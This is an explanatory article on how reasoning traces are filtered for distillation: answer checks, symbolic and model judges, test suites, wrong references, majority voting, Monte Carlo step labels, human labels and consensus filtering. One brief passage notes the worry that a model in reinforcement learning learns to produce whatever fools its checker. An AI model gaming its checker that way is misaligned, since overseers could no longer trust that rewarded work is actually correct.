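# Filtering Reasoning Traces for Distillation by Answer Agreement and Verifier Labels

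## What is reasoning distillation, and why is its training data filtered?

Reasoning distillation trains one language model, the student, on the written reasoning of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. The training data consists of reasoning traces, also called chains of thought, which are the steps the teacher writes out before its final answer to a problem.

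The appeal of distillation is largely economic, because models that reason at length are expensive to run and a much smaller student model can learn much of the same ability. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, compares distillation with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a reward strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), trained to imitate examples from the company's far larger R1 model, solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. A model of the same size and family trained with reinforcement learning instead solved 47.0%.

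The student learns by supervised fine-tuning: further training in which a model learns to reproduce given example texts token by token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. For a problem $x$ and a trace $y$ of $n$ tokens, training adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ so as to lower the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the student gives to the trace's next token, given the problem and everything in the trace so far. The loss is small when the student would probably have written the same thing. Truth appears nowhere in it. If a trace contains a false step, the student lowers its loss by learning to write the false step, just as it does by learning the true ones on either side. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LightReasoner*, object to this uniformity on grounds of cost, because training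 spends as much on trivial tokens as on crucial ones. But it is also the reason for filtering. Whatever standard of correctness the student is to absorb has to enter before training starts, through the choice of examples.

### From sampled traces to a training set

The usual yardstick is a reference answer, meaning the answer that the people building the dataset take as correct, whatever its source. It may come from a textbook or, less reassuringly, from a majority vote among a model's own attempts. For programming problems, a set of tests that the code must pass plays the same part. A verifier is a program, model or person that judges whether an answer, or a single step, is correct. With these in hand, the builders proceed roughly as follows:

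1. Sample $k$ traces from the teacher for each problem, with enough randomness that the attempts differ.
2. Extract the final answer from each trace, typically from a box or tag that the prompt told the teacher to use.
3. Compare that answer with the reference answer.
4. If a verifier for steps exists, have it label the intermediate steps correct or incorrect.
5. Discard every trace that fails a test.
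6. Deduplicate, so that fifty near-copies of one solution do not crowd out the rest.
7. Fine-tune the student on what remains.

Step 3 provides the answer filter, which keeps a trace only if its final answer agrees with the reference. Step 4 provides the step filter, which keeps a trace only if its intermediate steps agree with the step labels. Many pipelines use the answer filter but not the step filter. Sampling many traces and discarding most of the bad ones is called rejection sampling.

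In symbols, let $Y(x)=\{y_1,\dots,y_k\}$ be the traces that the teacher writes for problem $x$, let $a^*(x)$ be the reference answer, and let $v_j(y)$ be 1 if the verifier approves step $j$ of trace $y$ and 0 if it does not. The kept set is

$$K(x)=\{\,y\in Y(x) : \mathrm{Ans}(y)\equiv a^*(x)\ \text{ and }\ v_j(y)=1 \text{ for every checked step } j\,\}.$$

The sign $\equiv$ means "agrees with" under the pipeline's comparison rule. A pipeline without a step verifier omits the second condition. The training set is the union of the kept sets over all problems, after deduplication.

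A problem for which $K(x)$ is empty disappears from training, so the filter selects problems as well as traces. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) sampled a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model repeatedly on one large problem set. The model almost always solved about 40% of the problems and almost always failed on about 18%. The problems it fails on are the most likely to drop out, so the training set leans toward problems the teacher already solves easily. Many more problems are lost when the teacher makes only one attempt at each. One experimental arm in *Beyond the Answer* (2026) took one draft per question and kept it only if the answer was correct. Of 4,000 questions, 1,466 survived in one setting and 2,296 in another.

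### From STaR to current pipelines

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the basic loop, with one model as both teacher and student. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a handful of worked examples and had it write reasoning and an answer for thousands of questions. When it got a question wrong, they showed it the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led there. They fine-tuned the original model on the traces whose answers matched the reference, had the improved model write the next batch, and repeated this until accuracy stopped rising. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-way multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-J reached 72.5%. That was 12.5 points better than the same model trained to give answers directly, and close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model thirty times its size.

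Nobody had to check the reasoning, which Zelikman and colleagues count among the method's advantages. They also state the assumption that pays for it, namely that traces leading to correct answers are of better quality than traces leading to incorrect ones. As a claim about averages this is hard to quarrel with. For the individual trace, though, their own mathematics shows how blunt the instrument is. Write $p_M(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model $M$, given problem $x$, writes trace $y$, final answer included. To raise the expected number of correct answers, $J$, one follows the gradient

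$$\nabla J=\sum_{x}\ \sum_{y\,:\,\mathrm{Ans}(y)\equiv a^*(x)} p_M(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log p_M(y\mid x).$$

The inner sum includes only traces whose answers match the reference, and that restriction is STaR's filter. The method approximates the rest by taking one trace per problem, choosing the most likely token at each point, and making several training steps on the same batch. The filter removes the entire trace if its answer is wrong; otherwise, training raises the probability of the entire trace, including any bad steps. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that tasks where guessing often succeeds, such as yes-or-no decisions, yield many poor rationales.

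A year later, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, dropped the loop and drew many more samples per question, a method they called rejection sampling fine-tuning. They drew 100 traces for each training question in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They removed traces with wrong answers, used Python to filter out those with wrong calculations, and then kept one trace for each distinct list of equations. LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, scored 35.9% on the test questions after ordinary fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions. Adding the model's own filtered samples raised its score to 41.7%, and using samples pooled from several models raised it to 49.3%.

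Those gains depended less on how many traces passed than on how much they differed. Of LLaMA-7B's 100 traces per question, an average of 53.3 were correct, but only 5.25 were distinct. The 33-billion-parameter version got 88.7 right but gained nothing, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to its traces being too similar, with only 2.78 distinct ones per question.

In 2025, DeepSeek used the recipe at a larger scale. Its engineers sampled several responses per prompt from a version of R1 partway through training and kept only the correct ones. Fixed rules checked many of the answers; for some of the others, an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the response with the reference. The engineers also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, because people found them hard to read. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, and the engineers added about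 200,000 others on tasks such as writing and translation. They then fine-tuned six open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, for two or three passes over the data. *DeepSeek-R1* states that the students had no reinforcement learning afterwards, so their scores reflect imitation alone. The smallest student solved 28.9% of the AIME problems.

The method is still in ordinary use. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes sampling traces, keeping those with the correct answer and fine-tuning on them as "a standard recipe". *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller version, used to build a 3-billion-parameter model at Sina Weibo. The team had strong teachers write several traces per query, then screened the traces by checking answers, running code in a sandbox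 and taking majority votes among language models. They removed traces that had a wrong answer, failed when executed, or contained "evidently invalid reasoning steps". The finished model scored 94.3 on the 2026 AIME, but it also went through several rounds of reinforcement learning, so the score is weak evidence about the filter alone. Majority voting will presumably catch glaring errors, but it may miss errors that look like good mathematics.

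Other builders put most of their effort into choosing the problems. In *Closing the Data Loop*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) began with 11.4 million mathematics questions and ended with about 460,000. They removed most of the original questions as duplicates or overlaps with test sets. They then dropped questions that were malformed or had answers a program cannot easily check, and finally those that a small model could already solve or that a stronger model failed five times in a row. A teacher wrote five traces for each remaining problem, and a 7-billion-parameter verifier model kept those it judged consistent with the reference answer, so it acted as an answer filter.

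Gao and colleagues also removed every multiple-choice and true-or-false question, because a model can answer those correctly by guessing. By contrast, *Compress-Distill* (2026) lists 283,335 correct traces retained from one large teacher, about nine tenths of them from two multiple-choice collections, one of medical exam questions and one of algebra problems. A model can reason badly on such questions and still pick the right option fairly often.

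Some projects skip the filter. According to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the dataset Bespoke-Stratos used strict answer checks and code tests on R1's traces, while OpenThoughts3, which has 1.2 million examples, omits answer verification. Some forms of distillation have no fixed set of teacher traces to filter. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing one stage of reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own text and trains to match the probabilities that a teacher assigns to it.

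### Four ways to simplify 16/64

In a small example of filtering, the teacher writes four traces for the problem "simplify 16/64", whose reference answer is 1/4.

- Trace A divides top and bottom by 16 and gets 1/4.
- Trace B notices a 6 in the numerator and a 6 in the denominator, strikes both out, and gets 1/4.
- Trace C sets out to divide top and bottom by 16, miscalculates 64 ÷ 16 as 8, and gets 1/8.
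- Trace D correctly divides 16 by 64 and writes 0.25.

An answer filter keeps A and B and drops C. Whether it keeps D depends on how it compares answers. 0.25 and 1/4 are the same number, but a program that compares them as strings will reject D, and so might a strict reader who thinks the problem asked for a fraction. An ideal step filter would also remove B.

Trace B is a right-answer flawed trace, meaning that it ends in the correct answer but contains a false or invalid step. The calculation check that Yuan and colleagues used catches the slip in C, but it would also miss the flaw in B, because B's only equation, 16/64 = 1/4, is true and the error is in the reason B gives for it. Deduplication would not remove B either, because its list of equations differs from A's and it therefore counts as a second method. Trace C is discarded, even though its method works on every fraction.

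B's rule almost never works. Leaving aside trailing zeros, striking out a shared digit gives the right value for only four fractions below 1 with two-digit numerators and denominators: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. If a teacher struck out digits by habit, an answer filter would therefore remove most of its traces and keep only those where the rule happens to work. A student trained on the remaining traces would see the rule used but never see it fail. Given 12/24, it would strike out the 2s and answer 1/4, when the correct answer is 1/2.

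A real student might not do this, since one bad trace may sit among hundreds of thousands of sound ones. But students can learn more than correct answers. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that distillation can encourage them to reproduce their teachers' long and unnecessary reasoning, which an answer filter does not remove if the final answer is correct. We therefore need to know how much reasoning like trace B's gets past the filters in practice, and whether a student trained on it learns that 16/64 is 1/4 or learns to strike out the 6s.

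## How is a trace's answer checked, and when is the check itself wrong?

An answer filter depends on a rule for deciding when two answers agree. Such a rule can fail in two ways. It can reject a correct answer, which wastes a good trace, or accept a wrong one, which puts a bad trace into the training set. Let $\rho^-$ be the share of correct answers that the rule rejects, $\rho^+$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and $p$ the share of the teacher's traces that answer correctly. Among the kept traces, the share with wrong answers is then

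$$\frac{(1-p)\,\rho^+}{(1-p)\,\rho^+ + p\,(1-\rho^-)}.$$

If $\rho^+$ is zero, the rule accepts no wrong answers, so this fraction is also zero, however many correct answers it throws away.

Most measurements of these error rates come from research on reinforcement learning, where the same programs decide which attempts are rewarded. Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 such studies in *Checking the Checkers* and worry mainly that a model will learn during training to produce whatever fools its checker. A teacher writing traces for a dataset can't learn this from the task because it gets no reward for them, although it may have picked up such habits in earlier training. The plain error rates therefore matter most for filtering.

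### Strings, symbols, judges and tests

The crudest rule is exact match, which compares answers character by character and so rejects trace D's 0.25. It also rejects answers that differ only in spacing or notation. *TinyV* (2025) lists pairs that rule-based checkers can treat as different, such as "f(x) = 2 x" and "f(x)=2x", or the same interval written once ending in +∞ and once ending in ∞.

A symbolic check parses both answers as mathematical expressions and tests whether they are equal. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes one that extracts the answer following the reasoning and parses it with Math-Verify, an open-source library from Hugging Face. If the result matches the reference character for character, the answer passes. Otherwise, Math-Verify tests the two for equivalence. Skywork's engineers wrap the reference in a "boxed" command before parsing it, because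 parsing it bare can change the expression. Math-Verify may fail on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers.

A symbolic check accepts trace D. A purely symbolic check would also accept a trace that just repeated the question's 16/64 as its answer, because 16/64 equals 1/4 even though it isn't simplified.

Such false acceptances are rare in practice. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on problems from four mathematics datasets. Their standard was GPT-4o's verdicts, which agreed closely with those of human judges on a sample of 1,000. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct. But the checkers accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, 78% on one of the harder datasets, and fewer than 60% on general science questions. Their rules don't account for the fact that 3 hours is 180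 minutes, or that 0.5π and 90° can be the same angle. The checkers also missed more correct answers from strong models than from weak ones, which Huang and colleagues attribute to complex problems that only the strong models solve. The filter therefore discards the largest share of correct traces on hard problems, where good traces are already scarce.

A checker's results depend heavily on settings that few people look at. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, which were mathematically identical to the reference. Two configurations of a single library disagreed on about half of them. The audit also found that one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, presumably because it tolerated small relative errors. An error of that size is harmless in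 a measured length, but it makes the answer to a counting problem wrong.

A language model can judge answers more flexibly than rules can. It is shown the reference and the teacher's answer, often with the question, and asked whether the two answers agree. Huang and colleagues ran the rules first and used a model only on the answers the rules rejected, about one in six of which were correct. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose open model, recognized 51% of these correct answers, and 84% of the answers it approved were correct. A smaller model trained for verification recognized 86%, and 90% of the answers it approved were correct. Rules and model together recognized about three percentage points more of all correct answers than the rules alone, and more than 98% of the answers they accepted were correct.

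Model judges that aren't given the rules tend to accept too many wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based check rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. With the judge's rates, the formula above gives 21% wrong answers among the kept traces when the teacher is right 60% of the time, and 4% when it is right 90% of the time. However, one reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Some judges approve a response that is just a single colon, so it seems wise to discard empty and truncated traces before running one.

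In programming, tests take the place of a reference answer. Their results don't depend on how a program is written, which avoids most disagreements over form, but they cover only a few inputs. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, and the teacher's version starts from 0 and replaces it whenever it finds a larger number. This version passes every test in which the list contains a positive number, but for a list of −4 and −2 it returns 0 instead of −2.

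Errors of this kind are common enough to distort scores. According to Gupta and Joshi, enlarging the test suites of HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, 80-fold lowered models' pass rates by up to 19.3–28.9%. On MBPP, a similar set, the original tests accepted 15.3% of base-model samples that extended tests rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of those programs were wrong, so the extended tests also rejected correct ones. When language models wrote tests to repair weak suites, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution.

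### When the reference is wrong

So far the reference has been correct. Suppose the answer key for 16/64 has a misprint and gives 1/8. The filter now discards traces A, B and D and keeps C, the only one with an arithmetic error. When the reference is wrong, the filter keeps only traces with wrong answers, so it discards every sound trace.

Even prominent benchmarks contain wrong reference answers. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions, many of which the strongest models of early 2026 still failed. To find reliable physics questions for a study of models that monitor reasoning, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely reviewed 99 from this set and found that 16 had incorrect or unphysical reference answers. They used 79 questions in the study, 14 of them with corrected answers.

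They dropped other questions because more than one answer was defensible. One question on metal fatigue required assuming a maximum number of loading cycles. The answer key uses 10⁷, but 10⁶ is an equally standard choice. A filter would discard a trace that chose 10⁶, even if its physics was sound.

Questions this difficult are also difficult for the people who write the answer keys, so the 16% figure is not an estimate for the average training set. Easier collections also have this problem. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval are faulty. They also describe a study that collected model answers marked wrong to use as deliberately false references. Of these answers, 16.4% were actually correct, because the official answers were incomplete or the equivalence check had failed.

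A wrong reference answer does more harm when the teacher tends to make the same mistake, because many flawed traces then pass. If the reference answer is a misprint and the teacher is usually right, few traces will match it, and the problem will contribute little or nothing to training. Gao and colleagues drop a problem after a strong model fails it five times in a row. This rule will remove many misprints, along with some problems that are merely hard. It will not remove a problem whose reference answer contains a mistake the strong model also makes, because the check will mark the model's wrong answer correct.

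A reinforcement-learning study in Gupta and Joshi's survey gives some evidence of how much wrong reference answers hurt training. The study used a model's own wrong answers as references. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when a tenth of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Rechecking the references was the only remedy that worked. Supervised fine-tuning on filtered traces may respond differently to wrong references, but there too, something other than the filter presumably has to correct them.

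### Voting when there is no reference

Many problems have no trusted answer to check against. The easiest substitute is a majority vote, which takes the most frequent final answer among the teacher's own traces as the reference and keeps the traces that give it. The idea is that a problem has one correct answer and many wrong ones, so correct traces agree with each other while incorrect traces spread across different answers.

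Checking against a true reference answer removes the problems that the teacher always gets wrong. Voting keeps them in the training set with a wrong answer attached, because some answer always wins the vote. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the majority answer was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of 2024 AIME questions.

They also cite a more encouraging result from reinforcement learning. At the start of one training run, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct, because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong majority answer and so correctly received no reward. This helps little when building a dataset, because a filter discards the unrewarded traces anyway, and every trace it keeps for the other 63% of problems has a wrong answer.

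Requiring a large majority and dropping the problems on which traces disagree should help on average, because in the sampling experiment by Deng and colleagues, wrong answers became more varied as the model's error rate rose (a correlation of 0.55). On some problems, however, the model failed often and gave nearly the same wrong answer each time. Voting still keeps traces with that answer, even under a stricter threshold. For example, if a teacher model habitually cancels shared digits, its traces will agree that 12/24 simplifies to 1/4, and the vote will keep them all.

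Asking other models may help, if they make different mistakes. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, has several independently trained models solve each problem once and takes their most common answer. The method fails undetectably when all $M$ models agree on the same wrong answer, and Liu derives a formula for how often this happens. Let $p$ now be the models' average accuracy and $r$ the average correlation between two models' errors. Let $s$ be the probability that a model, when it errs, gives the particular wrong answer that attracts the others too. Then

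$$\Pr(\text{unanimous and wrong}) = s^M\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-p)\,b+j}{b+j},\qquad b=\frac{1}{r}-1.$$

The product is the probability that all $M$ models err on the same problem. If four models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, this probability is 0.8%. Liu measured an average correlation of 0.47 between models from different families, 0.52 between models of different sizes in one family, and 0.68 between repeated samples of a single model. At the same 70% accuracy, these correlations raise the probability to 11% for four models from different families and 18% for four samples of a single model.

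Whether models settle on the same wrong answer depends on the subject. On MATH-500, a panel of four models was unanimous on 85% of the problems and right on 99.5% of those. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was unanimous on only 13% and right on 77% of those. Liu inspected the six GPQA questions on which the grader marked a unanimous answer wrong. In two, the models were right and the grader had failed to match equivalent answers, in one case "1, 2, and 4" and "1, 2, 4". In the other four, the models shared a convention or an assumption. For example, all four gave an enthalpy per mole where the reference gave it per gram.

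Agreement can also be used to check code that has no tests. Liu counts two programs as agreeing if they produce identical outputs on the same inputs. On tasks where all the panel's programs agreed, they passed a separate set of tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% on tasks where the panel was split.

Liu also compared these substitutes as filters for training data. A model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 GSM8K problems, then trained on up to two solutions per problem whose answers matched a target. The target was the true answer, the majority answer of three other open models, or the majority answer among the model's own attempts. Liu repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

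| Target answer | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 1.5B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | +5.5 | +0.3 | +10.5 | +1.7 |
| Agreement among other models | +4.5 | −1.3 | +8.5 | +5.7 |
| Agreement with itself | +1.5 | −2.3 | +9.0 | +3.7 |

On MATH-500, agreement among other models gave the small model most of the benefit of true answers, while its own votes gave it much less. Liu's explanation is that the small model's samples repeat its systematic mistakes, so those mistakes win the vote and training reinforces them. The other models make different mistakes, so they outvote each other's errors. The gap disappears at 7 billion parameters, which Liu attributes to the larger model's own samples being reliable enough.

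Shared errors are a plausible explanation, but the experiment does not isolate them. Two of the three other models were 7-billion-parameter mathematics specialists, so their majority answer may have been right more often than the small model's. The results are also noisy, because each comes from one training run. For the larger model on GSM8K, true answers gave the smallest gain of the three, four points behind agreement among other models. That gap is larger than the three-point gap that shared errors are supposed to explain. The models here also trained on their own solutions, whereas in distillation the teacher does the voting. The teacher is usually strong, so its votes should be right more often, but voting will still fail on problems it consistently gets wrong.

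### The text outside the check

A checker examines only part of a trace, but the student trains on all of it. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter, 2026) gives examples from responses saved during a teacher's reinforcement learning. For coding tasks, the checker extracted the Python block from each response and ran only that. One response gave a correct function for removing duplicates from a list, closed the block, and continued into unrelated code for requesting permissions on Android phones. It ran to 6,945 tokens, while a clean solution to the same task took 114, and both passed. The longer response therefore contributes about 61 times as many terms to the training loss, most of them from text unrelated to the task.

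Another response correctly worked out that someone paints 1/5 of a wall in 9 minutes, then started discussing spelling. A third gave a correct program, then repeated the word "assistant" until it reached the limit of 8,192 tokens.

These responses come from a teacher still in training. The Android example dates from step 10, whereas Tiwari and colleagues treated the coding teacher at step 120 as finished, and its responses presumably wander less. When they picked one correct response at random for each of 3,252 coding tasks, only 14 hit the length limit. They suggest a simple filter for length or repetition, and for code one could also cut everything after the block that the checker ran. Neither measure addresses the reasoning that comes before the answer.

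## How do verifier labels test the steps inside a trace?

An answer key gives only the final answer to each problem, so testing the steps in a trace requires a separate label for each step. Builders get each label by asking people, measuring how often a model reaches the right answer when it continues from the step, having a model read the step, or applying explicit rules.

All of these methods make mistakes, and the mistakes accumulate, because one bad verdict is usually enough to discard a trace. Suppose a verifier rejects a sound step with probability $f$ and accepts a false one with probability $m$, independently at each step. A sound trace of $n$ steps then survives with probability $(1-f)^n$. If $f$ is 5%, about 60% of sound ten-step traces survive but only 36% of sound twenty-step traces, so the filter favors short reasoning. Now let $\phi$ be the share of incoming traces that contain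 exactly one false step, and let the others be sound and equally long. The share of flawed traces among those kept is

$$\frac{\phi\, m}{\phi\, m+(1-\phi)(1-f)}.$$

False alarms remove many traces but barely change the share of kept traces that are flawed, which depends mostly on $m$. If a fifth of the incoming traces are flawed and the verifier misses half of the errors, about 12% of the kept traces are flawed.

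### Asking people

The best-known human step labels come from OpenAI. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label the steps in solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. A model built on GPT-4 wrote the solutions. The labelers marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous, such as a valid step that was a poor idea. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Anyone who filters with it has to decide whether neutral steps pass.

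The labels stop at the first incorrect step. A filter that discards the whole trace because of one error doesn't need later labels, and stopping there avoids having to decide whether a step that follows validly from a false one is correct.

Because human labeling is expensive, Lightman and colleagues mainly showed people solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high rating from their current verifier. Each of these had to contain at least one error that the verifier had missed. This selection made the labels more informative, but it also skewed PRM800K heavily toward wrong answers. The dataset presumably has few examples like trace B, which gets the right answer by cancelling the 6s in 16/64, even though an answer filter lets such traces through.

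People can't label every new trace, so the labels mostly serve to train a verifier called a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. An experiment by Lightman and colleagues suggests that traces with right answers but flawed reasoning matter when training verifiers. They trained small verifiers to judge whole solutions, using either the answer check or a large process reward model to label which solutions were good. The verifiers trained with the large model's labels were noticeably better at picking out correct solutions. The researchers attribute this to the large model's better handling of solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

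Labels also depend on how the instructions define an error. Under the criteria in *VersaPRM* (2025), a true step counts as bad if checking it would take detailed calculation or an obscure reference. *LeanPRM* (2026) marks the first step that lacks a justification. In ProcessBench, a benchmark of solutions in which people located the first error, a missing justification counts only if it affects the validity of the solution. At three successive points in one training run, the LeanPRM verifier flagged an earlier step than the one marked in ProcessBench in 158, 236 and 379 cases. The difference in definitions may explain these early flags, but nobody has audited them. If it does, a filter using the stricter definition would discard traces that merely skip something obvious.

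### Continuing from the step

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) removed people from the labeling process by redefining a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To measure this, they cut a solution off after the step, had a model called the completer finish it several times, and compared each final answer with the reference. This is Monte Carlo estimation, which estimates a probability by random sampling.

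They used eight continuations. If $c_j$ of the eight continuations from step $j$ reach the reference answer, the "hard" label is

$$v_j=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c_j\ge 1,\\ 0 & \text{if } c_j=0,\end{cases}$$

and the "soft" label is the fraction $c_j/8$. Under the hard rule, a step is bad only if all eight continuations fail. That sounds lenient, but Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tried requiring more successes and found that the resulting verifiers got steadily worse.

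Trace C miscalculates 64 ÷ 16 as 8. Suppose seven continuations accept the 8 and answer 1/8, while the eighth multiplies 8 by 16, gets 128, corrects the 8 to 4 and answers 1/4. The rule labels the false step good because the completer recovered from it once. If the completer recovers with probability $q$ in each continuation, a false step gets a good label with probability $1-(1-q)^8$, which is 57% when $q$ is 10% and 90% when $q$ is 25%.

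Trace B is worse because the correct answer is already on the page after the step that strikes out the 6s, so all eight continuations will probably repeat it. Neither a stricter threshold nor a hundred continuations would help. The label measures whether the right answer can still be reached, so, like the answer check, it misses a bad step that produces the right answer.

For traces that have already passed an answer filter, the hard rule should add little. The rest of each trace is a continuation that reached the right answer, so every step has led to that answer at least once. When eight fresh continuations all fail, the problem may be too hard for the completer. If the completer succeeds from a sound step only 5% of the time, all eight continuations fail 66% of the time. The rule therefore tends to discard sound reasoning on hard problems and keep errors that are easy to repair.

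Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their definition introduces noise, but they found the labels useful. They had one model write 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems and used a verifier to choose among them. A verifier trained on the Monte Carlo labels chose a correct answer for 44.5% of the problems, compared with 40.4% for one trained only on whether final answers were correct. However, this test checks only final answers, so it can't show whether the labels identify the right steps as errors.

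Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on step labels from different sources and had it find the first error in ProcessBench solutions, or report that there was none. The F1 score below is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, averaged over four sets of problems. The last two columns cover only Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems.

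| Source of step labels | Training examples | Average F1 | Errors located, Omni-MATH | Sound solutions accepted, Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 4.0% | 95.0% |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| Model judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 22.3% | 95.4% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% |

On the hardest problems, a verifier trained on Monte Carlo labels from the Qwen data missed most errors and rejected almost half of the sound solutions. Both failures are to be expected from the Monte Carlo rule. The fairest comparison in the table is between the two Qwen rows, because those verifiers were trained on the same solutions with different labels. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the verifiers to pick the best of eight solutions and checked the final answers, the order reversed. The verifier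 trained on Qwen Monte Carlo labels did slightly better than the one trained on the judge's labels, and the one trained on human labels did worst.

A stricter version of the rule compares a step's success rate with that of the steps before it. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses it to label reasoning about software tests. The researchers checked 450 of the labels by hand and corrected 46 (about 10%).

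### Having a model read the step

A model acting as judge evaluates the step itself, so it can flag trace B's cancellation even though the answer is right. It can also take less compute, since a judge can go through a ten-step trace once, while Monte Carlo labels for the same trace take 80 continuations.

Even this takes a lot of compute at scale. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate that labeling the data for one of the Qwen verifiers, which combined both methods, took more than 17 billion generated tokens. They instead used a small verifier with many output heads, each giving its own estimate for a step, and sent a solution to the judge only if the heads disagreed or were unsure. The resulting verifier was as good as one trained on the full set of labels, with half the compute spent on labeling.

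The judge's reliability depends on the type of step it labels. *PRO-Step* (2026) covers models that answer questions by searching for information, and it uses QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, to label each step. When the researchers labeled 50 traces by hand, they agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of steps. They also audited agreement by type of step using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches, and only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, which is what a step filter is meant to check. The researchers attribute the low figure to the criterion, which asks whether a thought adds useful new information. Reasoning steps also made up only a tenth of the audit.

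General-purpose models also have practical problems as judges. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that changing a few words in the instructions could shift F1 by three or four points. Some judges repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, and others ignored the solution and solved the problem from scratch.

*Learning from Diverse Reasoning Paths with Routing and Collaboration* (Lei, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies a judge model after an answer filter. The teacher, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote traces in six styles, such as working backward from the answer or writing pseudocode. The researchers discarded every trace with a wrong answer. They then asked a separate model, the judge, whether each remaining trace contained invented or spurious steps, and kept only the traces it rated logically valid. Filtering by answer first saves money because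 the judge doesn't have to run on traces with wrong answers. However, every flawed trace that reaches the judge has a correct answer, which makes the trace look convincing.

Lei and colleagues removed the answer filter and the judge together, which lowered one student's average score on three benchmarks by about 4 points and another's by 13.5. The experiment therefore can't show how much the judge contributed.

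### Keeping only what two methods agree on

Monte Carlo labels and judges go wrong for different reasons, which suggests using each to check the other. In consensus filtering, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if both methods put the first error at the same step or both found none. This kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A verifier trained on these solutions located errors much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

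The filter's advantage over the judge alone was therefore that it needed less training data. The team's finished 7-billion-parameter verifier, which used the same filter, scored an average F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the much larger model used as the judge, scored 61.2 when asked to find the errors directly. The finished verifier still failed to locate nearly half of the errors in solutions with correct answers.

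Consensus offers less protection against bad steps when the final answer is right. Continuations from trace B's cancellation reach the correct answer, 1/4, so its Monte Carlo labels are all good. If the judge objects to the cancellation, the two methods disagree and the filter removes the trace, but the judge alone would have removed it too. If the judge misses the error, the methods agree and the trace stays. Monte Carlo labels can reveal an error the judge missed only when no continuation from it reaches the right answer, which is less likely when the trace itself went on to reach that answer.

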